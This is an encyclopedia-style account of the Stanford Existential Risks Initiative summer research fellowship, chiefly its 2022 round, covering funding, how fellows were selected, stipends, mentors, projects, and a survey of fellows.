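# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative summer research fellowship of 2022

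## How the fellowship began, and its first two summers

The summer research fellowship of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a ten-week programme that pays students and other junior researchers to work on a project about existential risk with a mentor's guidance. SERI, a group of Stanford faculty and students, launched in May 2020 and ran the first fellowship that summer as a remote programme for Stanford students. The second, in 2021, was a virtual internship of about 70 people, open to applicants worldwide. The third, in 2022, had about 30 fellows, some in an office in Berkeley, California, and the rest working remotely.

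### What SERI means by existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover, which excludes most disasters. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist who co-directs SERI, described such a collapse to The Stanford Daily (*Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats*, 2020) as one in which people lose their science and art, most can no longer read, and there is "no hope of recovery". COVID-19, then in its first spring, fell well short of that, and Luby and his co-director, Paul Edwards, did not teach it as an existential risk.

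SERI concentrates on four risks: nuclear war, pandemics, hostile or uncontrolled uses of artificial intelligence, and climate change together with other environmental damage that a thriving civilisation could not survive. This list comes from the 2026 fellowship notice published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which houses SERI. Luby and Edwards were already teaching about much the same risks in 2020.

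CISAC's notice also uses "existential risks" and "global catastrophic risks" as synonyms, though writers on the subject usually distinguish them. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people without destroying civilisation would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

In practice the organisers held applicants to something close to the stricter meaning. In its advice for the 2021 round, SERI asked for projects that would make it less likely, perhaps only very slightly, that civilisation collapses for good, that humanity dies out, or that its potential is "lastingly diminished" in some other way. The last clause is slightly wider than the definition above, since it would include, for example, a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A study of what climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away to cool the planet)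 was within scope because it concerned a worst case, but a study of what climate change is doing to health in California was not.

### A course, a student group and a funder

SERI grew out of a Stanford course. Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, the site of an air command base that he considered an easy target for Soviet missiles, and he kept thinking about human extinction throughout his medical career. In the summer of 2017 he wrote to Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask if he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards had just taken a job at Stanford and was still in Ann Arbor. He had worked on climate change for 30 years and, before that, had studied the role of computers in nuclear war. Edwards recalls in The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020) that he said yes within half an hour.

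The two first taught THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction", in spring 2019, and about 100 students took it the following year. Each student researched one threat, explaining first how it might come about and then how people might reduce it. The fellowship later asked for a longer version of this exercise.

In December 2019, five months before SERI launched, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended $250,000 for Stanford so that Luby and Edwards could expand their work, including student research and a speaker series. Good Ventures, the foundation that finances most of Open Philanthropy's grants, recorded the grant in *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* (2019). SERI launched with plans for a speaker series and paid summer projects, so the basic idea for the fellowship predates SERI.

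People from Stanford Effective Altruism, the campus branch of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, did much of the organising. The group had in effect one organiser until mid-2019, when a student, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, began to run it. By June 2020, The Stanford Daily reported, SERI had around 20 undergraduates, some from the course and some from the effective altruism group, and the first thing they did was design a summer programme.

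Accounts differ on who deserves credit for starting SERI. Stanford EA claims on its website to have launched it. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, traces it in its recommendation *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* to the course that the two professors taught together. Luby remembered that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", had got in touch, and that Open Philanthropy had approached him. The newspaper later amended its article to say that Jeyapragasan had designed SERI with others and had not brought the professors and the funder together. These accounts are reasonably compatible, since Luby and Edwards had the course, the Stanford positions and the grant, and the students had the time and the desire to build a programme.

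At the launch, The Stanford Daily described SERI as an alliance of CISAC, the university's programme in science, technology and society (which Edwards directed), Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruism community. The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, which includes CISAC, hosted it. By 2021 Founders Pledge was calling SERI a programme within CISAC. None of these sources explains why CISAC, rather than another partner, became SERI's home, but Luby and Edwards were already fellows there, and Open Philanthropy had previously funded the centre.

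SERI was financially insecure despite having Stanford's name and buildings. Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts paid for his work. Founders Pledge suggested that a donor might contribute $100,000 a year towards his salary.

### The summer of 2020

The first fellowship was remote and open only to Stanford students. SERI offered undergraduates $7,500 each for a full-time project, scheduled for ten weeks from 22 June to 28 August. Applicants had to propose a project and either find a mentor or let SERI match them with one. The Stanford Daily reported in May that students had to find their own mentors, and in June that SERI matched them. The organisers may have changed the rule or helped students who hadn't found a mentor.

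The plan, announced a month before the programme started, was for Open Philanthropy to pay for between 10 and 20 projects. The public sources give no count of the projects that SERI actually funded. The site menu on SERI's staff profile *Doug Rosales* links to "featured projects" from 2020 and 2021, but these may not be full lists. At $7,500 each, stipends for the planned projects would have cost between $75,000 and $150,000. The grant of December 2019 could have covered this, though no source ties that grant to the stipends.

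The number of applicants is also hard to establish. Jeyapragasan described scores of detailed applications, most often on climate change but also on nuclear policy and bioengineering. The newspaper added that accepting them all would have cost millions of dollars. These statements are hard to reconcile, because $2 million would have paid for more than 260 stipends, and "scores" suggests far fewer applications. Either the organisers were counting costs well beyond the stipends or one of the figures is imprecise, so an acceptance rate for 2020 calculated from them would be unreliable. Both statements do suggest that SERI had many more applicants than places in its first year, when it had existed for only a matter of days.

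Students who missed out on a stipend could still take part in SERI's speaker series or do a part-time project.

### The summer of 2021

For its second year, SERI kept the ten-week virtual format but dropped the requirement that applicants study at Stanford, so anyone in the world could apply. The organisers now called the programme an internship, although the menu on SERI's site lists both years under "Undergraduate Research Fellowship".

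The programme expanded partly because the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, one of the best-known research centres in the field, did not run its own summer fellowship in 2021. Some of the institute's researchers offered to help SERI run the Stanford programme instead, and Founders Pledge described them as co-hosts. SERI's organisers estimated that they were running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk that summer, and acknowledged that this was partly because the Oxford fellowship was not running.

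The internship had about 70 people, according to an estimate the organisers gave while the programme was under way. That figure doesn't show how many finished, and the number of applicants is missing for this year too. The programme was clearly larger than the one planned for 2020, which was to have at most 20 projects.

Jeyapragasan and a team of student organisers ran nearly all of it. They also held an online conference on existential risks on 17 and 18 April 2021, which drew more than 1,000 attendees from over 50 countries. They moved the internship's deadline to 21 April because it had clashed with the conference. The programme had little professional staff and depended heavily on a few students working very long hours.

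The funding is easier to document than the attendance. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for the 2021 stipends, which went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that received such grants on SERI's behalf. Divided among 70 people, the grant comes to $3,000 each. At the 2020 stipend of $7,500, it would have paid for 28. Either many interns received much less than $7,500, some received nothing, or other money made up the difference. The sources do not give the stipend for 2021.

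SERI also had other funding. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* (2021) records $1.5 million over two years, awarded to SERI in January 2021, with student fellowships among its purposes. In the spring, Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) listed $60,000 of general support. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) adds $347,000 for the collaboration between BERI and SERI, of which the investor Jaan Tallinn was to give $333,000 and Jed McCaleb the rest, though the fund warned that some of the grants on its list might fall through. Any of this money could have gone to interns or to other things. So if BERI spent all of the $210,000, the 2021 programme cost at least that much, but dividing that figure by the number of interns does not give the cost per intern.

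Even the date of that grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* (2021) gives an award date of May 2021, but Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2022), which recommended money for the following summer, refers back to the funder's support of March 2021. One may be the date of a decision and the other of a payment. Applications closed on 21 April, so SERI could have known its budget for stipends before choosing fellows if the grant came in March, but may have had to choose them first if it came in May.

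Founders Pledge saw SERI as a way to build an academic field and a supply of people to work in it. It warned donors that the results would come slowly and be hard to measure, because an undergraduate who takes up the subject may not be able to affect anything for years, and SERI would be only one influence among many. The warning carries some weight because it came from a charity that was recommending SERI and relied on Open Philanthropy's research to do so.

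### The fellowship and MATS

By 2022 SERI was running another summer programme in Berkeley that is easily confused with the fellowship. The ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, trains researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It began in late 2021 with a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week and a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Both programmes carried SERI's name, and two of the MATS organisers, Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, had previously worked on SERI's summer research programmes.

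In spring 2022, SERI advertised the summer research fellowship and the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS) within a month of each other. Bergerson's *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) is the call for the fellowship, and Kidd's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) is the call for MATS.

| | The fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change, with some projects on field building and other topics | AI alignment only |
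| Timetable | Ten weeks between June and August | Four weeks of part-time reading from 6 June, a two-week trial project, then eight weeks of research from 25 July to 16 September |
| Intended applicants | Mainly undergraduate and graduate students, though anyone could apply | People with technical research experience who already knew the field and wanted a career in it |
| Applicants from abroad | Remote places only, because SERI could not help with visas | Could come to Berkeley on a business visa |

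The deeper difference between the fellowship and MATS was who set the research question. In the fellowship's first two years, applicants proposed their own projects. The MATS organisers thought mentors' time was their scarcest resource, so each mentor wrote the selection questions for their own applicants, and scholars would normally begin on the mentor's research agenda. Kidd said openly that the programme would rather turn away a strong candidate than admit a weak one.

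MATS also admitted scholars in stages. They earned $6,000 for the reading and the trial project, and only those who did well went on to the eight weeks in Berkeley, which paid another $16,000. A reader of the announcement objected that careful students might not apply, because someone who failed the trial in mid-July would have lost most of a summer. Bergerson's call for the fellowship didn't mention a trial.

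Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship and MATS separately, although BERI received the money for both. The fellowship got $400,000 in June 2022. For that year's MATS cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,008,127, after an earlier $195,000 for the first cohort. MATS later left SERI and became an independent organisation, which received $3,382,029 for two further rounds, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. MATS alumni and their papers do not count as results of the fellowship, and a CV that mentions only "SERI, summer 2022" could refer to either programme.

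## Choosing and supporting the 2022 fellows

SERI took applications for the 2022 fellowship from 1 to 17 April. Bergerson posted the call for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The fellowship began on 13 June, which left the organisers eight weeks after the deadline to read applications, hold interviews, find mentors and get some of the fellows to Berkeley.

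### Who could apply

Anyone could apply to the 2022 programme, so the "undergraduate" label that SERI's website gives the first two programmes is inexact for that year. It is not known how many of the fellows were undergraduates.

The only firm restriction was the visa rule, which limited applicants from abroad to remote places. Bergerson's post may not have made clear at first that the remote places were open to everyone. A reader commented that, as they understood it, only people with the legal right to work in the United States could apply, and someone replied that the post had been updated.

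SERI advertised on the forum, at effective altruism conferences in London and Boston, and by contacting people individually. Anyone could apply, but the people most likely to hear about it were already in or close to the movement. The Swiss programme, CHERI, also advertised in university newsletters, which brought in most of its applicants who were new to existential risk. An organiser who wants newcomers could easily do the same.

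SERI has since gone back to recruiting at Stanford. Its *SERI Summer Fellowship* notice for 2025 limits the programme to Stanford students, as does CISAC's notice for 2026, which also requires fellows to work on campus.

### From project proposals to short answers

Applicants in 2020 and 2021 had to propose a research project. In 2022 SERI asked for short written answers instead. A programme coordinator and a cause area manager (the organiser in charge of one field, such as biosecurity) assessed the applications, and the cause area manager then interviewed candidates. Bergerson expected the form to take most people one to four hours.

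The cause area managers also matched fellows with mentors, so the same person could deal with a candidate from the application form to the start of the project. A manager who had interviewed a candidate would have a fair idea of which mentor would suit them. But a manager who misjudged a candidate on paper would also conduct the interview. CERI, the Cambridge programme, had two people mark each application blind before the interview stage. It is not known whether SERI's assessors also worked blind.

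SERI had previously given applicants detailed advice on writing a proposal. The document is undated, but it almost certainly belongs to the 2021 round. It links to a list of project ideas from 2020, and the organisers linked to advice of this kind, along with a schedule of office hours, in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer Research Internship* (2021), their call for that year. A proposal had to be under 500 words and contain four things:

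- a research question
- a method for answering it
- an argument that the project would help reduce the risk of a global or existential catastrophe
- the applicant's main doubts about the proposal

SERI illustrated its standards with pairs of good and bad examples, including one pair about what a fellow could finish in ten weeks. In the good example, the applicant would build deliberately simple models of bargaining during a crisis, to look for ways to stop the crisis escalating quickly. In the bad example, the applicant asked which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics. The pandemic question may well matter more, but no fellow could settle it in a summer, whereas one could build the bargaining models in that time.

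SERI also rejected a question about which institutions would better represent future generations, because several papers had already answered it. It did not accept "my studies of economics" as a method, and it wanted applicants to work out who might act on their findings and how to reach those people.

A proposal like this tests whether applicants can turn a large worry into a question of manageable size, which they will have to do as fellows. Writing one may also help the applicant. A former fellow on a comparable programme argues in *My experience on a summer research programme* that it can teach people a lot about whether research suits them. The proposal on that programme served more as a test than as a plan, since fellows could drop their proposed topic once they had a place.

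The drawback is that applying takes a lot of work, and more for some applicants than others. SERI advised inexperienced applicants to read the Wikipedia article on their topic, skim its references, look through the publications of relevant research organisations, and cite a few of them. Someone who already knows the field, or has a supervisor who does, can skip much of this. Rejected applicants get little in return for their work, and in 2022 there would have been nearly 300 of them.

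Short answers take applicants less effort and are easier for assessors to compare, since everyone answers the same questions. They also make sense if mentors will supply many of the project ideas. But they reveal less about how a person would approach research, so more depends on the interview. The comparable programme's interview lasted 20 minutes, and the former fellow had the impression that it was partly about whether applicants shared the aims of effective altruism and would fit the programme's culture. SERI's interview questions are not public, so it is unclear whether its managers were looking for the same things.

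The time saved may also have been modest. Four hours is a long time for short answers, and CERI's first form, which included an essay, took about two hours. CHERI compromised on the proposal by letting applicants submit either a one-page project or five possible research questions. It then interviewed candidates and gave them a questionnaire to assess their reasoning, with a short essay.

No public evidence shows which method picks better researchers. SERI changed the format, size and selection process between 2021 and 2022, so even a careful comparison of the two cohorts' work could not isolate the effect of dropping the proposal.

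The Existential Risk Alliance, which ran a similar fellowship in 2023, published some lessons from its own selection. It concluded that it should have told applicants more clearly how much experience it wanted, and that its first form should have been slightly shorter and come with a warning about its length. SERI had given such a warning, with its estimate of one to four hours. The alliance also recommended that one person mark every applicant's answer to a given question, instead of marking each application as a whole. This works well for short answers, because an assessor who reads 300 answers to the same question can hold them to the same standard, and a brilliant first answer can't affect the marks for the rest of the form.

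### How hard it was to get in

About 325 people applied to SERI and 33 took part, which is roughly 10%. CERI took 24 of about 650 applicants, or 4%, and CHERI took 21 of about 80, or 26%. These percentages count only people who took part, so the share of applicants who received an offer would be higher if anyone declined.

These rates do not rank the programmes by quality. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook advertising and offered ten paid weeks in Cambridge to "all aspiring researchers". Both would bring in applications whatever the standard of the programme. CHERI deliberately gave some of its places to people who knew little about existential risk, because it thought a summer would make more difference to them than to someone already committed to the field.

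The three pools of applicants probably also overlapped. One of SERI's mentors, commenting on its 2021 call for applications, urged readers to apply to other programmes as well, because people usually need to apply to many to get into one. Anyone who followed that advice in 2022 would be counted in two or three of the totals, and would have had a better chance of getting a place somewhere than any single acceptance rate suggests.

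SERI's 10% also combines two competitions. Only people who could already work in the United States were eligible for the places in Berkeley, and everyone else could compete only for the remote ones. The organisers did not publish separate figures, so the odds for applicants limited to remote places are unknown.

The size of the cohort is slightly uncertain. SERI's organisers reported 33 fellows, 12 in person and 21 remote, but they also gave 11 in person and 17 remote in the same set of figures, a total of 28. Some of these numbers reflected plans at the start of the summer, so a few late changes could explain the difference. With 28 fellows, the acceptance rate would be just under 9%.

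By either count, about three in five fellows worked remotely, although Bergerson had advertised an in-person programme. The visa rule explains only part of this, since some remote fellows were in the United States. They may have preferred to stay at home, or SERI may not have had the money or space for more people in Berkeley.

### Stipends and the grant

The fellowship ran for ten weeks, from 13 June to 19 August. Each fellow received $7,500, and SERI also paid for travel and accommodation for those who worked in person in Berkeley. An in-person place was therefore worth much more than a remote one, since remote fellows had to pay their rent out of the stipend.

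SERI had offered the same $7,500 in 2020, and that amount wasn't unusual at Stanford. Stanford's *CCSRE/Haas Community-Based Research (CBR) Fellowship (Summer 2020)* also offered up to $7,500 for ten weeks of full-time research. CERI paid £5,600 in 2022 (about $7,060 at the time) and added travel, accommodation and food. CHERI paid 6,000 Swiss francs, or about $6,000, for eight weeks, after raising its original offer considerably to match the other two. When the three programmes surveyed their fellows, all but two respondents were happy with the pay.

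Stipends for 33 fellows come to $247,500. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) records the $400,000 grant for that summer's programme, which would leave $152,500 after stipends, or $190,000 if there were only 28 fellows. Unless SERI used other funds, the remainder would have had to cover travel, housing, the office, the retreat and any staff pay. The actual budget is not public, so the individual costs are unknown.

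Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant was for the fellowship as a whole, whereas its 2021 grant was specifically for stipends. This fits the change in format, because the 2021 internship was virtual and needed no office or housing.

CERI received more money than SERI for fewer fellows. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* lists an Open Philanthropy grant of $509,543 for its 2022 programme, or about $21,000 per fellow, compared with about $12,000 for SERI. A large difference is expected because CERI housed and fed its fellows for ten weeks. These figures are grants divided by the number of fellows, and may differ considerably from what either programme spent.

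Open Philanthropy dates its grant to SERI to June 2022, the month the fellowship started and well after applications had closed. The funder may have promised the money earlier. If it hadn't, SERI was recruiting fellows before it knew it could pay them.

### The office, the events and the retreat

Most of what is known about daily life on the programme comes from Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*, an account by a student who moved to Berkeley for the summer to work as an assistant organiser, as a project for a scholarship scheme. The account is undated but almost certainly describes 2022, because the two earlier fellowships were entirely remote, while the one described had an office in Berkeley, a group of remote fellows and 30 researchers in all. The student says the fellowship lasted 12 weeks, perhaps counting preparation time.

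SERI rented its office from WeWork, a company that lets shared workspace. The student made the arrangements with WeWork, then fitted out the floor with help from a neighbour, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. The student wanted a bright, comfortable place where people working on different risks would run into each other, and thought that it did lead to more conversation and collaboration. This is plausible, but it is an organiser's opinion of their own work.

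The student and a community manager designed a programme of online events for the remote fellows. The student admits that this was hard because the fellows were spread across time zones in the United States and Europe. Nine in the morning in Berkeley, for example, is six in the evening in Paris. The student still considered the hybrid programme a success.

SERI also flew remote fellows to Berkeley for a three-day retreat. The student designed it to help remote and in-person fellows get to know each other and share what they had learned. The retreat presumably took place between 25 and 31 July, when the organisers' schedule had everyone together in person.

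The retreat took place in the seventh week of ten. By then, remote fellows had spent six weeks working with people they might never have met, and they had less than three weeks left to benefit from meeting them. CHERI, whose fellows also spent most of the summer apart, brought them together in the first week and again for the final weekend. Meeting at the start seems better if the aim is for fellows to help each other with their research, while a later retreat gives them more results to discuss.

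### The three summers compared

SERI changed the format or the entry rules every year, so experience from one summer does not transfer neatly to another.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Remote | Remote | Berkeley office or remote, with a retreat |
| Eligibility | Stanford students | Anyone in the world | Anyone, but remote places only for applicants from abroad |
| Selection | Project proposal | Project proposal of under 500 words | Short written answers and an interview |
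| Stipend | $7,500 | Unknown | $7,500, plus travel and housing for in-person fellows |
| Size | 10 to 20 projects planned | About 70 people | 33 people (28 on another count) |

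## Mentors and research projects

According to Open Philanthropy's grant page for 2022, the fellowship aimed to match promising students with mentors who work on reducing existential risk. SERI's organisers have explained roughly how they did the matching. The available public sources don't name any of the 2022 mentors or identify any of the 33 fellows' projects, though more is known about the 2021 projects.

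### How fellows got mentors

In 2020 some applicants found their own mentors. In 2022 the cause area managers matched fellows with mentors, using methods that varied a lot between fellows. Sometimes a manager began with the project a fellow wanted to do. In other cases the mentor may have supplied the question, which would fit with a later survey in which nearly all the fellows surveyed gave themselves less than half the credit for their project idea.

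A manager who starts with the fellow's idea for a project has to find an expert on that topic who is free for the summer, and may not know one. Starting with a mentor's question gives an inexperienced fellow something worth working on from the first day, but the fellow may care less about it.

CERI, the Cambridge programme, matched its fellows with mentors before the summer began. Its cause area leads considered each fellow's project and what mentoring would help them most in the long run. CHERI relied on its students' preferences and its own contacts. It is not known whether SERI had finished matching by 13 June, when its fellowship started. A fellow who waited two weeks for a mentor would have spent a fifth of the ten-week programme without one.

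The only information about who the mentors were in 2022 is the assistant organiser's description, on the Laidlaw Scholars Network, of "mentorship from leaders in the fields". Researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute helped to run the 2021 internship, but it is unclear which of them, if any, were mentors. It is also unknown how often fellows met their mentors in 2022. For 2025 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative promised weekly advice from a faculty member, a postdoctoral researcher or an industry expert, but the arrangements in 2022 may have been different.

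*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* names Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong as mentors for MATS, an alignment programme separate from the fellowship. One of them might also have advised a fellow, but the announcement doesn't show that any did.

### The missing projects of 2022

The assistant organiser mentioned 30 projects in different cause areas but gave no titles. The menu of featured projects on SERI's website stops at 2021. Several people posted work on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 that seems to have come from the internship. The forum's page of posts tagged with SERI's name includes the 2022 call for applications and the results of the fellows' survey, but no project from the summer of 2022.

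Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) asks whether humanity would be safer if superhuman AI arrived later. Its year and subject fit the SERI fellowship, but McAleese introduces it as a final project for ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a different summer course, so it doesn't count towards SERI's 33.

CERI's organisers left a much better record. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (2022) lists the Cambridge fellows' talks and mentors, though some mentors are anonymous. Jim Buhler, for example, studied cooperation and conflict between AI systems with Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and a third, unnamed mentor. Kirke Joamets, who worked on the danger "super pest" outbreaks pose to the world's food supply, had an anonymous mentor. An organiser can compile a list like this in perhaps a day while the fellows are still around to check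 it, but it takes much longer a few years later.

Without a published list of the 2022 projects, nobody outside the programme can judge the quality of that summer's research. Some fellows may have published their work without mentioning SERI, or carried it into a thesis or a job, and some biosecurity research is better kept private. A funder who wants to assess the research would have to ask SERI or BERI for the project list, or ask the fellows.

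### The projects of 2021

Nine projects appear in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*, a list of titles without authors or mentors.

| Field | Featured projects of 2021 |
|---|---|
| AI and technology races | Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Suboptimal Demonstrations and Alternative Solution Concepts |
| | Learning to Give Advice from User Feedback in the Wild |
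| | Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races |
| | Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races |
| Biosecurity | Modelling a Global Outbreak of a hypothetical human-transmissible Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 |
| | Biosafety and Biosecurity of Engineered Microbial Consortia |
| Nuclear risk | South-Asian Nuclear Risk: Nationalism, Media and Public Opinion in India |
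| Food | Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios: Envisioning Feasible Balanced Diets on Resilient Foods |
| Ecosystems | Novel Ecosystems: The New Normal and Management Approaches |

Most of these titles fit SERI's advice to concentrate on worst cases. The nutrition project, for instance, is about what people could eat if something such as smoke from a nuclear war blocked much of the sunlight that crops need. "Resilient foods" are foods people could still produce then, like seaweed or mushrooms. The project on novel ecosystems is harder to connect with human extinction, at least from its title.

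The treaty project addresses a central problem in AI governance. Countries or companies racing to build a powerful technology may cut corners on safety because they are afraid of coming second. They might all prefer a slower race, but there is no world government to force them to keep a promise to slow down. Under a self-enforcing treaty, each party does better by complying than by cheating, for example because the others would respond to a breach by racing again. Such a treaty works only if the parties can detect cheating and react before the cheater wins the race.

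The nine featured projects are probably a selection, and perhaps a flattering one, since about 70 interns must have produced more. For example, the nine don't include "Fanaticism in AI: SERI Project", which Jake Arft-Guatelli posted on the forum on 24 September 2021. (In decision theory, fanaticism means giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one.)

Other posts with SERI's tag are less certain to have come from the internship. Lennart Heim's four-part series "Transformative AI and Compute", published between September and November 2021, covers the computing power used for AI, how to forecast it and how governments might use it to govern the technology. Ben Stewart's "Does sequence obfuscation present a bio-threat? Probably not (yet)", from 3 September, assesses whether disguising genetic sequences is a danger. The tag and the dates make it likely that both came from the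 internship, but forum users also put the tag on conference announcements and on a general review of AI alignment research.

The 2020 projects are still unidentified. The archive in SERI's site menu is the obvious place to start looking for them, and applicants in 2021 could read about earlier projects on SERI's pages at CISAC.

### One project in detail: learning what people want by watching them

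Sage Bergerson, who posted the call for the 2022 fellowship, had written one of the nine featured projects the year before. The paper lists Bergerson's affiliation as SERI and gives a New York University email address, which suggests the internship reached students outside Stanford.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reviewed research on how an AI system could learn people's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to get a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone act, infers the reward that person seems to be pursuing, and can then use the inferred reward to guide its own actions. The multi-agent version does this for several people whose choices affect one another, such as drivers merging into one lane.

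Early methods assumed that the person being watched was acting optimally. But people make mistakes, and a system built on that assumption will treat those mistakes as preferences. If I miss my turn on the way home, it may infer that I wanted to go somewhere else.

Bergerson illustrates the problem with the Allais paradox, in which people choose between two pairs of gambles.

| | First gamble (A) | Second gamble (B) |
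|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't allow this combination. Write u(1), u(5) and u(0) for the value a person places on $1 million, $5 million and nothing. Someone who prefers A in the first choice must have

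u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring B in the second choice means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

which simplifies to

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other, so no set of values could explain both choices. A system that looks for such a set will misread what the person wants.

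Bergerson distinguishes two ways in which people fall short of the ideal. One is random noise, as when a football team passes badly on a rainy day. The other is systematic error from biases and mental shortcuts. For example, a player who pays too much attention to nearby options will keep shooting when a pass to a distant teammate would be better. A system can average out the effect of rain over many games, but it can't average out the bias because it is present in every game.

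The most successful approach to noise in the review was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Under this assumption, people usually do what is good for them, but not always. The drawback is that calculating these probabilities requires a sum over every possible course of action, which is practical only for small problems.

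One study in the review tested the method on a simulated game in which two players control a ball on a beam. The researchers added random errors to the measurements. The method still worked well when the players cooperated, but when they competed, its estimates got worse once the signal was less than 100 times as powerful as the noise (20 decibels). Bergerson concluded that competitive games needed more research.

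Accounting for people's biases requires a model of how they think. Another study estimated how deeply each person reasons about the others. A driver at the lowest level ignores what other drivers are thinking, a driver at the next level assumes the others are at the lowest level, and so on. The researchers tested their method on artificial games and on real data from drivers forced to merge, but only with two people at a time. The method assumed that each driver always reasons to the same depth, though the driving data suggested that the depth fluctuates while drivers are still competing for position.

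The review's other subject is how to predict what a group will do. Researchers often assume a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. This requires people to be far more rational than they are, and some games have several equilibria with no way to tell which one the players will reach. Bergerson found looser alternatives more promising, such as correlated equilibrium, in which people can coordinate through a shared signal like a traffic light. Bergerson suggested that a method combining this sort of flexibility with reasoning about other people's reasoning might describe real social behaviour well. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison of studies that used different games and measures, so somebody would still have to build and test the method.

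The paper is an encouraging example of what one person can do in a summer. SERI had warned applicants that it was rarely excited by shallow overviews of problems that already had experts working on them. The paper is an overview, but it focuses on two specific weaknesses in one technique, and it needed no laboratory or new data. Its link to existential risk is looser than SERI's advice seemed to require. The introduction presents the technique as a way for machines to learn skilled behaviour from people and to help groups reach better outcomes, but doesn't explain how that would make a catastrophe less likely.

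## What the fellows gained, and what followed

There is no public list of the 2022 projects, but a good deal is known about what fellows thought of their summer. SERI, CERI and CHERI gave their fellows questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end of the programmes, and the joint results came out in September 2022.

### How the survey worked

Organisers from the three programmes suggested hypotheses and then agreed on the questions at a meeting. The person who analysed the answers disclosed that they had worked with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but did not run its fellowship from day to day. They also said which questions had been badly worded.

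The three programmes had about 78 fellows between them. Of these, 68 answered at least one questionnaire, 50 completed the last one and only 20 completed all three.

The organisers worried that fellows would hold back criticism if their answers could identify them. In a small field, someone's programme, subject and gender might be enough to identify them. So fellows made up a private code and entered it on every questionnaire, and only the last one asked for their programme, subject and gender. The analyst could therefore attribute an earlier answer to a SERI fellow only if that person also completed the last questionnaire with the same code. Of the 50 people who finished the last questionnaire, the analyst could match 29 with their answers from the middle of the summer and 25 with their answers from the start. Some fellows had also chosen identical codes, so another four sets of answers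 were lost.

The findings about how individual fellows changed therefore come from about a third of them, only some of whom were SERI fellows. The results may also be too positive, because someone who'd had a miserable summer had little reason to fill in a third form. An organiser repeating the survey could avoid much of this by handing out random codes on the first day and asking for the programme's name every time.

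### Commitment to the field

At the start and end of the summer, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average across the three programmes was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise. SERI's fellows were about as committed as CERI's, while CHERI's fellows scored roughly one standard deviation lower.

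The analyst suggested that a ceiling effect might explain the lack of change, since people who start at 0.8 can't go much higher. This is only a partial explanation, because the scale left room for a fellow to move from 0.8 to 0.9, which would have halved their stated chance of not spending five years in the field.

The small number of matched answers is at least as much of a problem. If fellows' estimates typically moved up or down by 0.15, the average change among 25 fellows would have a standard error of 0.15/√25 = 0.03, so a real average increase of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. For eight fellows from a single programme, the standard error would be about 0.05. Yet an increase of 0.05 across SERI's 33 fellows would mean one or two more people working on existential risk for at least five years, which a funder might care about a lot.

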